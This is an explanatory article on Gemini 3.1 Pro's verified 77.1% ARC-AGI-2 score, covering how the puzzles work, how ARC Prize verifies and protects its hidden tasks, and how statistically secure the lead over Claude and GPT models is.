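# Gemini 3.1 Pro's verified 77.1% score on ARC-AGI-2 and how it compares with rival models

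## What did Google report, and what does ARC-AGI-2 test?

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large language model that Google released in preview on 19 February 2026, three months after its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The text of Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, gave a single benchmark result, a "verified score of 77.1%" on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of puzzles drawn on coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, which the solver has to work out from a few solved examples. The puzzles come from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, and "verified" means that the foundation ran the model on them itself to obtain the score.

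A comparison table on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page set the result beside those of four other models.

| Model | Company | Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | high | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | max | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | max | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | xhigh | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | high | 31.1% |

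Google described the result as "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro". "Reasoning performance" here is best read as the score on ARC-AGI-2, which rose from 31.1% to 77.1%, because no other score in the table doubled. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the new model rose from 37.5% to 44.4% without tools. On GPQA Diamond, which tests scientific knowledge, it rose from 91.9% to 94.3%, though a score that starts above 90% has no room to double. On MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images together with text, it fell from 81.0% to 80.5%. The score on APEX-Agents, a set of long professional tasks, came closest to doubling, rising from 18.4% to 33.5%.

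ARC Prize also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, which dates from 2019. The model scored 98%, which Google's announcement left out. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the AI commentator thezvi reproduced ARC Prize's post with the scores on both versions.

The reasoning effort column matters when interpreting the scores. Current models usually write out working before they answer, trying ideas and checking them, and reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much of this they do. The working is made of tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one, and companies bill customers by the token. Each company names its own levels of reasoning effort, so Google's "high", Anthropic's "max" and OpenAI's "xhigh" do not stand for equal amounts of thinking.

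*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google spends much more computation on each answer, used 138,000 tokens on the same puzzle. Because each score applies to a model at a particular level of effort, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a reasoning model as a line of connected points, one for each level. The lines typically flatten as thinking time grows.

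### How a puzzle works

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the format in 2019 to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Most AI tests at the time rewarded skill in one field or recall of facts. Chollet wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for, so each one, called a task, follows a different rule. Solvers need only the knowledge that small children have: that objects persist, how to count a few things, what symmetry is, and when two shapes touch.

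A task begins with a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that the task's hidden rule produces from it. The solver then sees a test input and must construct its output, including choosing the height and width, which may differ from the input's. Grids range from a single cell to 30 rows by 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

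According to ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the online repository of public tasks, an answer counts only if every cell is correct. People and machines both get two attempts at each test grid.

People see the grids as coloured squares, but the task files and language-model prompts represent each grid as a list of rows, and each row as a list of integers from 0 to 9 that stand for colours. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* illustrates this with a very simple task. The first input is `[[1, 0], [0, 0]]`, a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, and its output is `[[1, 1], [1, 1]]`. Two more pairs do the same with colours 4 and 6. The rule is to fill the grid with whatever colour is present, so a test grid containing a single 8 becomes a grid of four 8s.

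The following task, invented for illustration, is a little harder and closer in spirit to ARC-AGI-2. Zero stands for an empty cell.

```
               Input          Output

Example 1      1 0 0 0        1 0 0 0
               0 0 5 0        0 0 0 0
               0 0 0 0        0 0 5 0

Example 2      2 0 0 0        2 0 0 0
               0 5 0 0        0 0 0 5
               0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0

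Example 3      1 0 0 7        1 0 0 0
               0 3 0 0        0 0 0 0
               0 0 0 0        0 3 0 7

Test           2 0 6 0        ?
               0 0 0 0
               4 0 0 0
```

The corner cell sets the direction in which the other coloured cell moves, with 1 for down and 2 for right. In the first example, the corner is 1 and stays put while the 5 drops by one row. In the second, the corner is 2 and the 5 moves right. The moving cell is 5 both times, so its colour can't explain the change of direction, but its starting position could. The third example rules that out, because the 3 starts exactly where the 5 started in the second example, yet it falls, and the corner is 1 again.

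In all three examples, each coloured cell moves until it reaches the edge of the grid. The number in the corner does not set the distance. It matches the distance in the first example, where the corner is 1 and the 5 moves one step, and in the second, where the corner is 2 and the 5 moves two steps. But in the third, the corner is 1 and the 7 falls two rows.

The corner of the test grid is 2, so everything moves right. The 6 goes one cell to the edge, and the 4 crosses the whole bottom row:

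```
2 0 0 6
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 4
```

A solver who moved the 4 only as far as the third column would get ten of the twelve cells right but score zero.

The invented task also shows why solvers get two attempts. If the test grid had two coloured cells in the same row, the second might stop beside the first or cover it. The examples don't show which, so a careful solver would submit one answer of each kind. In the post that launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) explains that it allows two attempts because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and take two guesses to resolve, and because the second guess guards against mistakes in the data.

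A language model would receive the test grid above as `[[2,0,6,0],[0,0,0,0],[4,0,0,0]]` and would have to write back `[[2,0,0,6],[0,0,0,0],[0,0,0,4]]`. The integers are only labels, so their numerical values don't matter to the puzzle. When the 5 in the first example drops by one row, a person sees it move to the neighbouring cell, but in the list of numbers it moves four places along, and in a grid thirty columns wide it would move thirty. In the version of the benchmark that ships with EvalScope's *arc agi 2*, a third party's testing software, prompts average about 8,000 characters and the longest has more than 25,000. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the model has to return a grid without running code or searching the web.

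### Why ARC-AGI-1 needed a successor

For about five years, the first version was hard for every kind of AI system. The winner of a 2020 competition scored 20%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) recounts that companies then scaled up their language models more than ten-thousandfold, but the best score by early 2024 was still only around 34%. Scores jumped in December 2024, when OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that the preview scored 76% with 6 samples and 88% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times the computation.

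When one system scores 88% on a test, the test has little room left to rank later systems. The highest-scoring people could already solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, so even a perfect score was well below the limits of human ability.

Chollet and colleagues list other weaknesses. Nearly half of the hidden competition tasks were vulnerable to brute force. No single 2020 entry scored above 20%, but together that year's entries solved 49% of the tasks, and most of the successful ones searched through huge numbers of candidate programs until one reproduced the examples. Success at such a search depends more on computing power than on insight. The foundation had also used the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions and disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals little about the tasks, but thousands of them let competitors tune their systems to those particular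 tasks. The public tasks were also easier than the hidden ones, which made it hard to compare scores on the two sets.

On the ARC Prize's *Results* page, ten of the releases listed from June to November 2026 have the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Those ten score between 89.2% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so scores on the newer version are also approaching the maximum.

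### What ARC-AGI-2 added

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, keeping the format of the first version so that existing software would still work. It removed every task that any entry in the 2020 competition had solved from the evaluation sets, then wrote new tasks based on what reasoning models of the time got wrong. The new grids are generally larger, with more objects and more ideas per task. Every task takes a person some deliberate thought, while many in the first version could be solved almost at a glance. At least two people still solved each new task within two attempts.

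ARC-AGI-2 is harder than ARC-AGI-1 mostly because of how its rules combine. A typical ARC-AGI-1 task had one overall transformation, such as "objects fall down". ARC Prize found that in early 2025 reasoning models could consistently discover and apply such a rule when it was the only one, or one of very few, but struggled when several rules applied at once and affected each other. In one public ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each shape into the matching hole. Each operation is easy on its own, but the right size for a shape depends on the hole it has to fill, so the solver cannot work out the operations separately.

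Some tasks also require several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Chollet and colleagues give the example of a task in which the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on the last. The solver has practically no way to tell where the fifth object goes without having placed the first four. An early mistake makes the later steps wrong too, and the whole answer then fails because it must match the solution exactly.

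In other tasks the rule depends on context. In one, the solver takes shapes out of the grid and stacks them on the left or right side, depending on the colour of each shape's outline. In the invented puzzle above, the direction, down or right, similarly depends on the corner cell. According to the launch post, models tended to focus on surface patterns and miss the principle that determines which case applies.

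The last addition is symbols whose meaning a solver can learn only from the task itself. In one public task, small coloured rectangles with holes in them act as a key, and a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. ARC Prize reported that models attempting such tasks checked for symmetry, tried mirroring and identified connected elements, but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything.

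In May 2025 OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and no other system did better on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise, so ARC-AGI-2 could not rank models in its first months. By February 2026 the five models in Google's table scored from 31.1% to 77.1%, which is the range where a test separates systems best.

### Task sets and part credit

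ARC Prize publishes a large training set of tasks, which vary widely in difficulty, and an evaluation set on which developers can test their own systems. It keeps two other evaluation sets hidden.

| Set | Tasks | Who sees the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, training | 1,000 | anyone | learning the format and the basic concepts |
| Public, evaluation | 120 | anyone | developers' own tests |
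| Semi-private | 120 | tested models, through their providers' interfaces | verified scores; standings during the competition |
| Private | 120 | a few trusted people | final ranking of the offline competition |

Gemini scored 77.1% on the semi-private set. It could not be tested on the private set because competition entries must run without an internet connection, and Gemini runs on Google's servers. The systems that can enter are much smaller, and the best of them scored 24% on the private set in 2025.

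ARC Prize balanced the three evaluation sets using how often people solved each task, so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. A model that has learned nothing specific to the public tasks should therefore score about the same on all three. Nobody could assume this with ARC-AGI-1, whose hidden sets held 100 tasks each.

The 77.1% score doesn't match a whole number of solved tasks because ARC-AGI-2 gives partial credit. Out of 120 tasks, solving 92 would give 76.7% and solving 93 would give 77.5%. Of the candidate tasks that ARC Prize tried out on people, 68% had one test grid, 29% had two, 3% had three and a handful had four. Strictly, a task is solved only when all of its test grids are right. But the score is an average over test outputs, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, so a model that gets one of two grids right still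 earns some credit.

The published scores are consistent with giving all 120 tasks equal weight and dividing each task's credit equally among its test grids. Under that method, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score equals about 92.5 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's 82.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 70 and GPT-5.2's 63.5. Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% equals about 37 and a third tasks, which would require a task with three test grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have solved at most 92 tasks completely, and fewer if it earned half credit on several tasks.

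## How does ARC Prize verify a score?

Companies quote ARC-AGI scores when they launch products or raise money, but developers often use different tasks and prompts, so their scores are hard to compare. ARC Prize (2025) gave this as its reason for announcing the ARC Prize Verified programme on 4 November 2025. A score counts as verified only if it comes from the hidden tasks and ARC Prize's own process.

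For example, in April 2026 a team called Noemon reported 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 with a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro that proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists this as a self-reported score on public tasks, which could have been in Gemini's training data. It is therefore not comparable with the verified 77.1%, even though both results used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

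### One run, step by step

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the procedure most fully. Its current version dates from late 2026, but the test code was already public when Gemini was tested months earlier.

A run begins with a configuration, a short entry that specifies which model to call and how. *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), ARC Prize's documentation for the code, lists what an entry contained as of January 2026: the provider's exact name for the model, a maximum output length, prices per million tokens, and any special settings. The entry's name usually includes the reasoning level.

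The code then sends each semi-private task to the provider's API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. According to Chollet and colleagues, the prompt does not mention ARC-AGI or that the grid numbers stand for colours.

The model answers with a grid, without running code or searching the web. A search query could expose part of a hidden puzzle. ARC Prize keeps tools off by default and promises to declare any exception in the public configuration. However, ARC Prize controls only what it requests and does not see what happens on a company's servers before the answer comes back.

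A model may give two answers, called attempts, for each test grid. If the provider's server fails to respond, the code retries the request within the same attempt. If answers are still missing after the retries, ARC Prize marks them wrong, according to the notes on its *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard*. An unreliable server can lower a model's score this way. Such failures are more common at high reasoning levels, where the model takes longer to answer. If ARC Prize cannot complete testing at a level reliably, it may leave that level out, and it promises to explain why.

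Finally, a scoring program compares each returned grid with the solution. ARC Prize uses a single run. *Model Evaluation* (2026), Google DeepMind's description of how it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think that February, explains that for its own tests the company averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce random variation. It took its ARC-AGI-2 figures from ARC Prize's website.

Each repeat of Gemini's test would have sent the hidden tasks to Google again, and ARC Prize wants to limit how often outside companies receive them. The test itself was inexpensive. ARC Prize's post, which thezvi reproduced, put the cost at $0.96 per task, or about $115 for all 120.

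A run on the semi-private tasks may cost at most $10,000. The o3 preview that scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 would have exceeded this limit on a single task, since Chollet and colleagues estimate that it cost $20,000 per task. The cap keeps testing affordable for a small nonprofit, but the verified scores therefore do not show what a model could do with an unlimited budget.

ARC Prize must also publish a score within 30 days of the model's release, or within 30 days of the end of testing if the model is already public. Sponsors cannot extend this deadline, so a company cannot hold back a poor score for a model it sells. Google included the 77.1% score in its launch announcement, which means ARC Prize had tested the model before the launch.

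The deadline does not apply to models that a company never releases. In principle, a company could submit several versions, release the one with the best score and leave the other scores unpublished. ARC Prize discourages this by telling companies that its tests are not a development tool and not to expect repeated feedback.

### How ARC Prize protects the hidden tasks

ARC Prize cannot test Gemini without sending the tasks to Google. It therefore requires every provider to sign a zero data retention agreement, which commits the company not to keep the data it receives during the test. ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. These are contractual promises, and the policy does not mention inspecting the companies' servers.

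ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time despite these agreements, which is why it calls the set "semi-private". In January 2026, a month before Gemini's result, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the 120 tasks "carry some risk of leakage" because commercial companies had received them. By then the tasks had been in use for about ten months, and ARC Prize had sent them out again for each new model or reasoning level.

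A leak would expose only the examples and the test inputs, because the model does not receive the solutions. But people can solve these puzzles, so anyone who kept the tasks could work out the answers and train a model on them.

ARC Prize also limits the damage by releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, so that the most important comparisons move to fresh tasks. It tests only selected models. A company that sells access to its models must have monthly revenue above $10 million to qualify, on the theory that a business with many customers has to build models that are good at more than one benchmark. If a company targets the hidden tasks or manipulates its results, ARC Prize may remove its scores, announce the removal, and bar the company from future tests.

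Outsiders can check the results on the public tasks. ARC Prize publishes each model's answers, how long it took, how much it cost, and its score on every task. Anyone willing to pay for the tokens can also run the same code on the same tasks. Outsiders can't check the semi-private results this way, because publishing the answers would reveal a lot about the puzzles.

### The gap between public and semi-private scores

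ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing each model's scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, deliberately or by accident, so a model may do better on those than on tasks it has never seen. If the difference shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too.

Early results on ARC-AGI-1 show how large the gap can be. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives these scores:

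| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program search | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, a 2020 program | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

Training on public tasks is only one possible cause of these gaps, since the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 were also easier.

ARC Prize balanced the ARC-AGI-2 sets for difficulty, so a large gap between a model's public and semi-private scores is more informative on that benchmark. But a small gap is ambiguous. Suppose one model scores 85% on the public tasks and 75% on the semi-private ones, and a later model scores 90% on both. Readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the later model is better at solving new puzzles or its developer trained it on leaked ones.

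ARC Prize's policy limits the gap between public and semi-private scores only for open-source systems that outside developers submit. It accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score if the two results are within 3 percentage points, or about three and a half tasks out of 120. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version made of small games. The policy sets no limit for models that ARC Prize tests through a company's API, as it did with Gemini.

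### Funding and oversight

ARC Prize depends on donations, some from companies whose models it tests. In November 2025 it announced that five AI labs had become sponsors and that their money would go towards ARC-AGI-3. It also said donations do not influence testing or scoring.

Google is one of ARC Prize's donors. In March 2026, the organization's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* page listed Google first, with $100,000, the largest amount disclosed. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google's AI Studio, gave another $5,000. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list.

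The donations gave Google little opportunity to influence the 77.1% score. ARC Prize had finished the ARC-AGI-2 tasks before it announced its first donations from AI labs, and a program marks the answers, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is good enough. A sponsor would have more to gain from influencing which models the foundation tests, when it publishes, or what the next benchmark measures.

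Under the policy, sponsors get no say over testing or publication, no privileged access to the hidden tasks, and no special influence over future benchmarks. But the donation page offered something close to influence over future benchmarks. It listed benefits for some donors that included joining advisory groups and contributing to "next-gen benchmark criteria", and major contributors might be invited to join the board.

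Board members and staff must disclose any personal interest in a company whose models ARC Prize tests, including shares, advisory roles and past or future jobs. Anyone with such an interest must stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing their results. The board has three members: François Chollet, Mike Knoop and the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt. Chollet worked at Google until 2024, so under this rule the other two would have to decide on Google's models. The policy does not record who has stepped aside in any given case.

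A panel of academics provides outside oversight. The first four members, named in November 2025, were the psychologist Todd Gureckis of New York University and the computer scientists Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. By late 2026 the policy listed all of them except Van den Broeck. The panel reviews the scoring method, the security of the tasks and the standards for publication. It does not review every result, so its existence doesn't show that anyone outside ARC Prize checked the Gemini run.

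### Which rules applied in February 2026?

Because the current policy is newer than Gemini's score, some of its rules may be newer too. Earlier documents confirm several of them.

| Rule or practice | In writing by |
|---|---|
| Only scores on hidden tasks count as verified | November 2025 |
| Donations do not affect scoring | November 2025 |
| Academics review the testing method | November 2025 |
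| Public test code, with a configuration for each model | January 2026 |
| Prompt does not mention ARC-AGI | January 2026 |
| Leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run | March 2026 |
| Single run, tools off, no data retention, 30-day deadline, recusal, 3-point rule | late 2026 |

The rules in the last row may well be older than the date beside them. ARC Prize already had a testing policy in November 2025, and the donor labs had agreed to it. But the announcement doesn't list the policy's terms, so we can't tell from it whether each of these rules applied to Gemini's test three months later.

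### What "verified" certifies

The 77.1% score is verified, meaning that ARC Prize ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the semi-private tasks, at the model's high reasoning effort. Google did not choose the tasks or mark the answers.

The score applies only to the set-up that ARC Prize tested, because the software around a model, called a harness, can change the result a great deal. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself and 54% in a harness from the company Poetiq, which made the model revise its solutions repeatedly. ARC Prize verified both scores.

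The effect can be even larger on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

Verification also does not show that a second run would give the same score. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a puzzle once and fail it the next time. A single run cannot show how much the total score would vary.

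ARC Prize also doesn't check how a company trained its model. A developer may use the public training tasks and could add any number of invented puzzles like them. The hidden tasks prevent a model from succeeding by memorising published answers, but they don't rule out heavy practice on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues suspected that such practice was already raising scores before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

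## How large was the lead over rival models?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.3 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, 18.8 more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.2 more than GPT-5.2 and 46.0 more than Gemini 3 Pro. The test has only 120 tasks, so chance could plausibly explain the lead over Opus, but not the other three leads. A week earlier, Google had published a higher verified score from a mode that runs on the same model.

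### Which runs did Google compare?

Google's table gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 68.8%, but some other comparisons use 69.2%, including *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Both scores are genuine but come from different effort levels. Opus 4.6 has four levels: low, medium, high (the default) and max. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, ARC Prize measured 69.17% at high effort, with up to 120,000 tokens of thinking. The 68.8% in that document's summary table is the score at max effort. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists both scores with their effort levels.

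Opus therefore did slightly better at the lower setting, by half a task out of 120. Anthropic says the scores were very similar because the puzzles require so much reasoning that Opus used up its thinking tokens at every effort level. Sonnet 4.6 also did better at high effort (60.4%) than at max (58.3%), a difference of two and a half tasks.

Google used the max-effort scores for Opus and Sonnet, as Anthropic does in its own summary tables. With the high-effort scores, Gemini's lead would have been 7.9 points over Opus and 16.7 over Sonnet.

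GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI's standard reasoning version, scored 52.9%, which OpenAI lists as verified. OpenAI also sold a more expensive version, GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 54.2% at high effort. ARC Prize could not verify a score for Pro at xhigh, the next effort level up, because the requests timed out. A completed run might have reduced Gemini's lead over OpenAI.

The models in the table also differ in age. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten weeks before Gemini 3.1 Pro (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*). Google included OpenAI's newer GPT-5.3-Codex in the table, but without an ARC-AGI-2 score. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 came out in the same month as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

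Part of Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 may simply reflect its release ten weeks later, because scores on this benchmark were rising quickly. GPT-5.2 gained 35 points over GPT-5.1, which scored 17.6%. Opus 4.6 gained 31 points over Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 gained 45 over Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 was smaller than any of these gains.

Google's table covers only models running by themselves. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that Land's refinement system, which generates many candidate solutions and judges them before answering, had a verified score of 72.9% on 3 February 2026. That was higher than either Opus score.

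The table below adds the missing runs to Google's. All the scores are verified.

| System | Effort | ARC-AGI-2 | Lead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, in points | In Google's table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, February 2026 | n/a | 84.6% | −7.5 | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 77.1% | n/a | yes |
| Land's refinement system | n/a | 72.9% | 4.2 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 69.2% | 7.9 | no |
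| Claude Opus 4.6 | max | 68.8% | 8.3 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 60.4% | 16.7 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | max | 58.3% | 18.8 | yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | high | 54.2% | 22.9 | no |
| GPT-5.2 | xhigh | 52.9% | 24.2 | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | high | 31.1% | 46.0 | yes |

### Deep Think's higher score

The 84.6% at the top of the table comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, published the week before Gemini 3.1 Pro was released. This version of Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its name suggests Gemini 3 Pro. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, it called the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, describes the mode as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro".

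Both scores therefore come from the same underlying model, with and without Deep Think's extra computation. The 77.1% was the highest score in Google's table, but not the highest verified score at the time.

Deep Think had also raised the previous model's score. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card lists Gemini 3 Pro with Deep Think at 45.1%, 14 points above its standard score. The gain on Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 7.5 points, but the newer model had less room to improve. Deep Think recovered about a fifth of the points Gemini 3 Pro had missed and about a third of those Gemini 3.1 Pro had missed. Google may have changed Deep Think itself between the two tests, so the second gain may not come from extra computation alone.

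The extra computation does not help equally with every kind of task. When Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking ability with and without Deep Think, the results did not suggest that the mode made the model more capable. After accounting for the cost of computation, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think.

On its Deep Think page, Google DeepMind compares the 84.6% score from its most computation-heavy mode with the scores of the standard versions of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Deep Think leads them by 15.8 and 31.7 points, respectively. The table for Gemini 3.1 Pro is fairer because it leaves out both Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro.

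### How much of the lead could be chance?

A score on 120 tasks is an estimate of how well a model would do on puzzles of this kind in general. Suppose ARC Prize had drawn its tasks at random from an endless supply of similar puzzles, and Gemini could solve 77.1% of that supply. Some draws would happen to suit Gemini and others would not, so its score would vary from one set of 120 to the next. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the formula is:

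```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )
               = √( 0.771 × 0.229 / 120 )
               = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points
```

The standard error is about four and a half tasks. About 95% of such tests would give a score within two standard errors of the true value, here roughly 70% to 85%.

Opus's 68.8% lies just outside that range, but that alone doesn't make Gemini's lead secure, because Opus's score also has a standard error of 4.2 points. Combining the two standard errors gives a standard error for the lead of √(3.8² + 4.2²), or about 5.7 points.

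The lead divided by its standard error is called *z*. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as statistically significant when *z* is at least 1.96. If two models were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in about one test in twenty.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with | Lead | Standard error of the lead | *z* | Chance of so large a gap between equally good models |
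|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 8.3 | 5.7 | 1.5 | about 1 in 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 18.8 | 5.9 | 3.2 | about 1 in 700 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 24.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 46.0 | 5.7 | 8.1 | less than 1 in a trillion |

By this calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly better at these puzzles than Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and its predecessor. Its true lead over Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 19 points, and the best single estimate is 8.3. Gemini was probably the better of the two, but establishing an 8.3-point lead by this method would take about 220 tasks, nearly twice as many as the test has.

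Deep Think's lead over the standard Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be due to chance (*z* = 1.5), but the same model had more computation, which is an independent reason to believe the difference is real. Deep Think's lead over Opus has a *z* of 2.9, so Google's lead over Anthropic is more secure if Deep Think counts.

The formula treats every task as solved or failed. Partial credit makes the scores vary slightly less, so the true standard errors are probably a little smaller. Counting every test grid as a separate question would make the standard errors too small, because grids in the same task share a rule, and a model that misses the rule will probably fail them all. Land counted 167 test grids in the 120 public evaluation tasks, and using 167 in the formula would reduce Gemini's standard error to 3.3 points. *Clustered* standard errors allow for such links between answers. *evalci* (2026),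 a paper that introduces software for calculating them, reports that they can be more than three times as large as simple ones on some tests. The effect would be much smaller on ARC-AGI-2, where most tasks have one test grid and few have more than two.

The calculation covers two sources of luck, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise* comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. If Gemini always solved the same 77% of the tasks and never solved the rest, a second run on those tasks would give the same score, and all the uncertainty would be data noise. If it had a 77% chance on every task, all the uncertainty would be prediction noise, and a second run could easily differ by four or five tasks. Models probably fall between these extremes.

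Because ARC Prize uses a single run, its results do not show where Gemini falls, but scores at different effort levels give a hint. Sonnet 4.6 lost 2.1 points when its effort rose from high to max. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 gained 2.1 points from the same change, rising from 88.3% to 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). More thinking may have helped one model and hurt the other, but differences of two or three tasks could also be ordinary variation between runs. According to *evalci*, two runs of one model can differ on some tests by more than the published gap between two models.

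### Comparing the models task by task

Gemini and Opus attempted the same 120 tasks, but the *z* values in the table are calculated as if each model had received its own random set. If the shared tasks happened to be unusually hard, both scores would be lower, and much of that effect would cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two models' results on each task.

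Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed help show which model is better. Gemini's score was equivalent to solving about ten more tasks than Opus. Ignoring partial credit, the number of tasks only Gemini solved must therefore exceed the number only Opus solved by about ten. Many pairs of numbers fit, and some support Gemini's lead more strongly than others, because *z* for a paired comparison is approximately the difference between the two numbers divided by the square root of their sum.

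| Tasks only Gemini solved | Tasks only Opus solved | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 29 | 19 | 1.4 |

In the top row, Gemini solved every task that Opus did and ten more, which would be strong evidence that it was better. The bottom row is roughly what would happen if the models' successes were unrelated, so its *z* is close to the earlier 1.5. The lead is significant if the models' results differ on no more than about 26 tasks, or about 20 under an exact test, which is more reliable for such small numbers.

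Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the true numbers probably lie above the bottom row. Wang compared many pairs of models on a range of tests and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. For Gemini and Opus, that would be around 4 points instead of 5.7, which would put *z* at about 2, the conventional threshold. But Wang did not derive this rule from ARC-AGI-2, and these two models may solve more or fewer of the same questions than a typical pair.

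Researchers would need each model's result on every semi-private task to settle the matter. ARC Prize has these results but publishes only the totals. The two counts in the table above would be enough for a basic test, and ARC Prize could publish them without revealing anything about the puzzles. Outsiders can already compare the models on the public tasks, but those tasks may have been in either model's training data.

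Repeating the runs would also help. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, and averaging several runs reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the gap between typical pairs of models that solve about half the questions must reach about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. With pairing and repeated runs, 2 to 4 points can be enough.

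*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores and, when they compare models, also publish the paired differences and their standard errors. Google's table gives only the scores.

### The older benchmark

ARC Prize also tested these models on ARC-AGI-1, where they ranked in the same order as on ARC-AGI-2 but scored closer together. Each row below uses the same effort level for both benchmarks.

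| Model | Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 98% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 94.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | xhigh | 90.5% | not verified |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 86.5% | 60.4% |
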